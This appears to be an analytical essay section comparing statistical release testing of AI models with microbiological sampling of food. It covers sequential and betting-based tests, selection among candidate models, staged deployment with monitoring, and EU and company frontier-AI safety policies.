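Classical statisticians object that frequent checking gives a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose a developer checks after every response and releases the model as soon as there is a 95% probability that its rate of harmful responses is below one in 1,000. With a uniform prior, a model whose rate is exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the earliest opportunity, after about 2,990 clean responses. If it gives one harmful response, it can still pass after about 4,740 responses, and if it gives more, it can pass later. Its chance of passing within 10,500 responses is about 13%, and it would be certain to pass eventually if the developer kept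 testing indefinitely. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about classical significance tests in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

Both calculations are correct, but the 13% applies to one model with a known rate, while the 95% applies to all the models that pass. The 95% holds under any stopping rule if the candidates' rates follow the prior. If most candidates' rates are slightly above the limit, the uniform prior is wrong, and each extra check lets more of those models through.

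### Choosing among candidates

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models that each produce harmful output at a rate of one in 1,000, and tests each on 3,000 fresh prompts. The chance that at least one model produces no harmful output in its test is 64%. If the developer picks that model and analyses it alone, a uniform prior gives 95% confidence that its rate is below one in 1,000.

The other 19 candidates would have averaged about three harmful responses each, which suggests that the winner was lucky. A hierarchical model like the one for Swedish chicken flocks can account for this by estimating how much the candidates differ. If they hardly differ, it pulls the winner's estimate towards the common rate. Picking the best candidate is therefore legitimate as long as the analysis includes the other candidates' results.

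No such correction is available once the developer has tuned a candidate to the test. Suppose users are equally likely to send any of a million prompts, and 1,000 of these always produce harm. A test of 3,000 random prompts finds about three of them. The developer trains the model to refuse those three and repeats the same test, which now finds no harm. If the training had no effect on other prompts, 997 harmful ones remain. It may well have fixed some of those too, but the developer would have to test new prompts to find out.

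A milder form of the same problem occurs when a developer never trains on the test prompts but keeps the training settings that score best on them, which still fits the model to the test. The safest remedy is to keep the final test prompts away from the people who train the model and to use each set once. Ten attempts at a 3,000-prompt test then need 30,000 prompts, which is expensive if experts have to write them.

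### Tests that allow constant checking

Statisticians have developed tests that keep their error rate no matter when the tester stops, and usually explain these tests as betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model's harmful-output rate is at or above the limit. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. A developer who releases the model only when the wealth reaches $20 therefore has a consumer's risk of at most 5%, even when checking after every response.

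One way to bet on a limit of p₀ is to pick a lower rate, p₁, that the developer hopes the model has. After n responses, k of them harmful, the wealth is:

wealth = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (p₁/p₀)ᵏ

This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio in Kaur's release rule, so multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds of p₁ over p₀. With a limit of one in 1,000 and a hoped-for rate of one in 10,000, each harmless response raises the wealth by 0.09% and each harmful one cuts it by 90%. If no response is harmful, the model passes after 3,327 responses, compared with 2,995 for a fixed test with the same consumer's risk. Unlike the fixed test, this one lets the developer continue after a harmful response, which adds about 2,560 harmless responses to the number needed.

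The guarantee also fails if the developer discards results and starts again. A gambler who starts over with a new dollar after every loss will eventually reach $20. With five separate attempts, the chance that a bad model passes can be as high as 23%. A developer who wants to test five candidates and keep the overall risk at 5% can require each to reach $100, which takes about 5,110 clean responses. If the number of candidates isn't fixed in advance, the targets can double from $40 for the first to $80 for the second, $160 for the third and so on, because the corresponding risks of 1/40, 1/80, 1/160 and so on add up to 5%.

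Zhou and colleagues apply betting to audits in which the auditor chooses each new case after seeing the last result. Practitioners often use only 10 to 50 such cases. The auditor bets against the claim that the model meets a minimum standard for every group of inputs above a certain size. Suppose the standard is 90% correct answers and the auditor starts with $1 and bets on 70%. Each wrong answer triples the auditor's wealth and each right one reduces it by 22%, so three wrong answers in a row raise it to $27, which is enough to refute the claim. Zhou and colleagues report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 cases. Showing that a rate is below one in 1,000 still takes thousands of cases.

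Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues therefore run another bet at the same time, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failing group. Because a weak auditor can miss failing groups, winning this bet by itself shows only that the model passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that it also shows the model meets the standard everywhere if the auditor would always find any existing failing group given enough cases.

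*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to construct a confidence interval for a model's average score on a benchmark. The method chooses questions using predictions from earlier data, but the interval remains valid after every question, even if the predictions are poor.

Cho and Sun's *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) deals with single outputs instead of whole models. An AI system writes a program, checks it, revises it and decides when to release it. A wrong program gets another chance to pass the check at every revision. Cho and Sun compared each program's score on 30 tests with the scores of earlier programs that had looked good but were wrong, and accumulated the evidence as a bet. They tried this on 30 tasks that the system never solved in ten attempts and 148 that it solved at least once. A rule that released a program as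 soon as the system seemed confident released wrong programs on 77% of the unsolved tasks. With a 10% limit on false releases, the betting rule released no wrong programs on the unsolved tasks and released programs for 77% of the solved tasks, all of them correct.

Without accumulation, the same comparison never led to a release at that limit, because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the reference set had perfect scores. One perfect score was therefore weak evidence, but several in a row were enough for release. The guarantee assumes that new wrong programs score no better than those in the reference set, and Cho and Sun show that small violations of this assumption add up with every revision.

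Like a classical sampling plan, an always-valid test limits only the chance that a bad model passes. The developer still needs a prior to calculate the chance that a passing model is bad.

### After a rejection

EU food law has two kinds of microbiological criterion, which differ mainly in what happens after a failure. A food safety criterion applies to products on the market. According to Ricci and colleagues, a firm must withdraw food from sale if it fails this criterion, or may reprocess it if it has not yet reached the shops. A process hygiene criterion applies during processing or at the end of the production line, and a firm that fails it must correct its process. The Campylobacter rule for slaughterhouses is an example of this second kind.

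Reprocessing works well for food because its effect is predictable. Enough heat will kill the bacteria in a batch whether there were ten or ten million, and the firm doesn't have to know where they came from. Retraining a model is less predictable, since it may remove the harmful behaviour that the test found, suppress it only on similar prompts, or create a new problem elsewhere. The retrained model is a new batch, and the old model's test results count only to the extent that the developer can justify a link between the two.

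Adding a filter to a model is similar to heating a batch of food. If the model gave three harmful responses in 3,000, the posterior mean of its harmful response rate under a uniform prior is about one in 750. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful responses would reduce that to about one in 7,500. But the developer needs to test the 90% figure separately, on the kinds of harm this model produces, and attackers will look for whatever the filter misses. Restricting access to trusted users leaves the model unchanged but changes the prompts it receives, so the developer needs a new estimate for that group.

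The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) follows the same logic. If a model's risks are unacceptable, a developer that has signed the code must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again before going ahead.

### How much testing reduces illness

Rejecting batches can prevent surprisingly little illness. In *Modeling the Impact of Between-lot and Within-lot Variability in Listeria monocytogenes Contamination*, Chen, Pouillot and Van Doren (2025) studied Listeria in ready-to-eat foods where it doesn't multiply. This bacterium can cause a severe infection called listeriosis. They used a survey of more than 27,000 samples from American shops, 0.15% to 0.61% of which contained the bacterium, depending on the type of food. They then simulated testing every lot and replacing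 each rejected lot with an uncontaminated one. The table shows the results for a plan that takes ten 5-gram samples from each lot and rejects the lot if any is positive.

| Food | Cases per billion servings without testing | With testing | Lots rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.4% |
| Produce | 6.25 | 5.98 | 2.1% |
| Seafood | 17.0 | 16.0 | 4.5% |
| Other | 8.72 | 8.19 | 2.9% |

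The reduction was between 2% and 6%. With a plan using five 25-gram samples, it was 1% to 3%. In Sweden, the main Campylobacter rule cut the risk from accepted chicken by about 60%.

Much of the difference depends on how the contamination is spread across lots. Chen and colleagues had no data on single lots, so they assumed that every lot contained the same small share of contaminated items. When they assumed instead that 10% of lots contained all the contaminated items, the reduction for dairy food under the five-sample plan rose from about 1% to 7%. Testing worked very well in hypothetical scenarios with heavy contamination, and in one it cut cases 362-fold. The assumption that rejected lots are replaced with uncontaminated ones is also generous. In a scenario with low contamination, Chen and colleagues found little benefit if the replacements were lots that had merely tested negative.

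Preventing bacterial growth after the test would protect consumers much better than adding samples. In another scenario, testing reduced the number of cases per billion servings from 1.18 to 1.06. If the bacteria had multiplied tenfold between the shop and the plate, the number would have been 9.67 even with testing, and with hundredfold growth it would have been 80.2.

### Controlling the process

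Chen and colleagues conclude that tests of finished food are best used to verify preventive controls. They add that the indirect effect of testing may be greater than the effect of rejecting lots. A producer that loses many lots has a financial reason to find and remove the source of contamination, which makes later lots safer whether or not anyone tests them.

Test results that are weak evidence about individual lots can together be strong evidence about the process that produces them. Under the five-sample plan in Chen and colleagues' study, about 2.5% of seafood lots fail, so a factory that makes 400 lots a year should expect about ten failures. If contamination worsens until 5% of lots fail, it should expect 20. An alarm set at 18 failures would go off in fewer than 2% of normal years, but in about 70% of years with the higher failure rate.

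An AI developer's process controls include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. The case for relying on them is strongest for rare and severe harms, where no practical number of test prompts would show that the rate is low enough. But the developer can't verify its process the way the seafood factory does, because it releases a few models a year rather than 400 lots and often changes the process between releases. It can instead test the controls one at a time, for example by planting harmful documents in the training data and counting how many the filter removes.

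Food producers also know more about why their controls work. Heating milk to a given temperature kills a known proportion of bacteria, but nobody can yet give a comparable figure for safety training. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product than food producers do, although these tests are no better at finding rare failures in AI than in food.

### What developers must show before release

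The EU code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, mainly by model capabilities, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They may estimate probability and severity with numbers or with labels such as "moderate". Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request. Five samples give a reviewer an idea of what the test was like but are too few to reliably reveal a rare failure.

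Companies' policies have a similar structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements shared by twelve developers' policies, including capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights and safeguards for deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" capability for severe harm can't be deployed until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

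Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, the argument should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. In the stricter first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

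None of these release conditions limits the rate of harmful output. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The definition, as quoted in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no probability.

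Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and that relying on arguments leaves more flexibility. It acknowledges that people may disagree about what makes a good argument. Such a rule isn't strictly a release gate, because nobody can tell in advance which results would lead to a rejection. But it can include evidence that a count of harmful responses would leave out, such as how hard the model is to steal.

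xAI's experience shows that a number alone doesn't solve this problem. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, already contained the limits on restricted answers and dishonesty that the company had dropped by June 2026. The critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI did not say whether the first limit applied with or without jailbreaks. That choice could decide whether a model passed.

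The essay's version on LessWrong, an online forum, also describes how xAI handled its coding model Grok Code Fast 1. xAI wrote that its results on the honesty test raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The limit contained no exception for coding models. If a developer can add an exception after seeing the result, the limit has the same weakness as a test that the developer can repeat until the model passes.

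### Releasing in stages

A developer can leave some decisions until after release. The EU code's examples of safeguards include staged access, where the developer starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring results arrive. xAI's June 2026 framework lets the company reserve a model's full functions for trusted partners and government agencies. Data from observed use can also update the posterior, and they come from real prompts, which deployment simulation can only approximate.

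Monitoring will miss some harmful outputs. If it finds a share d of them, then n uses carry about as much information as d × n test responses. Consider a developer who starts with a uniform prior and 3,000 clean test responses, expects monitoring to find half of all harmful outputs, and allows at most ten expected harmful outputs per stage. The estimated rate is one in 3,000, so the first stage can have 30,000 uses. If monitoring finds nothing, the 30,000 uses count as 15,000 clean responses, the estimate falls to one in 18,000, and the second stage can have 180,000 uses. The table shows what could happen next.

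| Harmful outputs found in the second stage | Estimated rate | Uses allowed in the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 108,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 36,000 | 360,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 9,800 | 98,000 |

This schedule grows much faster than the stages based on Bishop and colleagues' method because it allows a few harmful outputs, while the goal of their method is to have none. It is suitable for insults or bad advice, but not for a harm that would be disastrous the first time it happened.

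The schedule also depends heavily on d, the share of harmful outputs that monitoring finds. If d is 5% instead of half, two findings in the second stage imply a rate of about one in 4,500, eight times the estimate in the table. The third stage would then produce about 80 harmful outputs instead of ten. xAI says in its 2025 frameworks that people mostly use AI in private, so outsiders report fewer problems than they would on social media. A developer can measure d by sending known harmful conversations through its monitoring system, although these may be easier to spot than real ones.

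Early users may also behave better than later ones, particularly if the developer has vetted them, and attackers need time to find out what works. A long clean record can then make the developer slow to notice that the rate has risen. Suppose the developer starts with $1, bets that the rate is one in 1,000 against the claim that it is at most one in 10,000, and withdraws the model if the wealth passes $20. Each harmful output found multiplies the wealth by ten, so two early on would trigger a withdrawal. After 30,000 clean uses, the wealth would have shrunk so much that triggering one would take at least 14 harmful outputs. Zhou and colleagues include versions of their tests for failures that begin partway through. A simpler precaution is to start a new bet at regular intervals and divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among the bets.

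Some models keep learning while people use them. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) argues that an ordinary sequential test of such a model's released outputs is invalid, because every training step changes the model and the score that decides which outputs it releases. Its method runs an always-valid test for each of several cut-offs on that score and lets the model act only at a cut-off that has passed.

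Staged release works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but once it has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep using the model and remove its safeguards. The EU code therefore suggests holding back the weights at first. A developer that plans to publish them later has to decide using the evidence it has at that point, as a food producer does when a batch leaves the warehouse, but the developer can't issue a recall.
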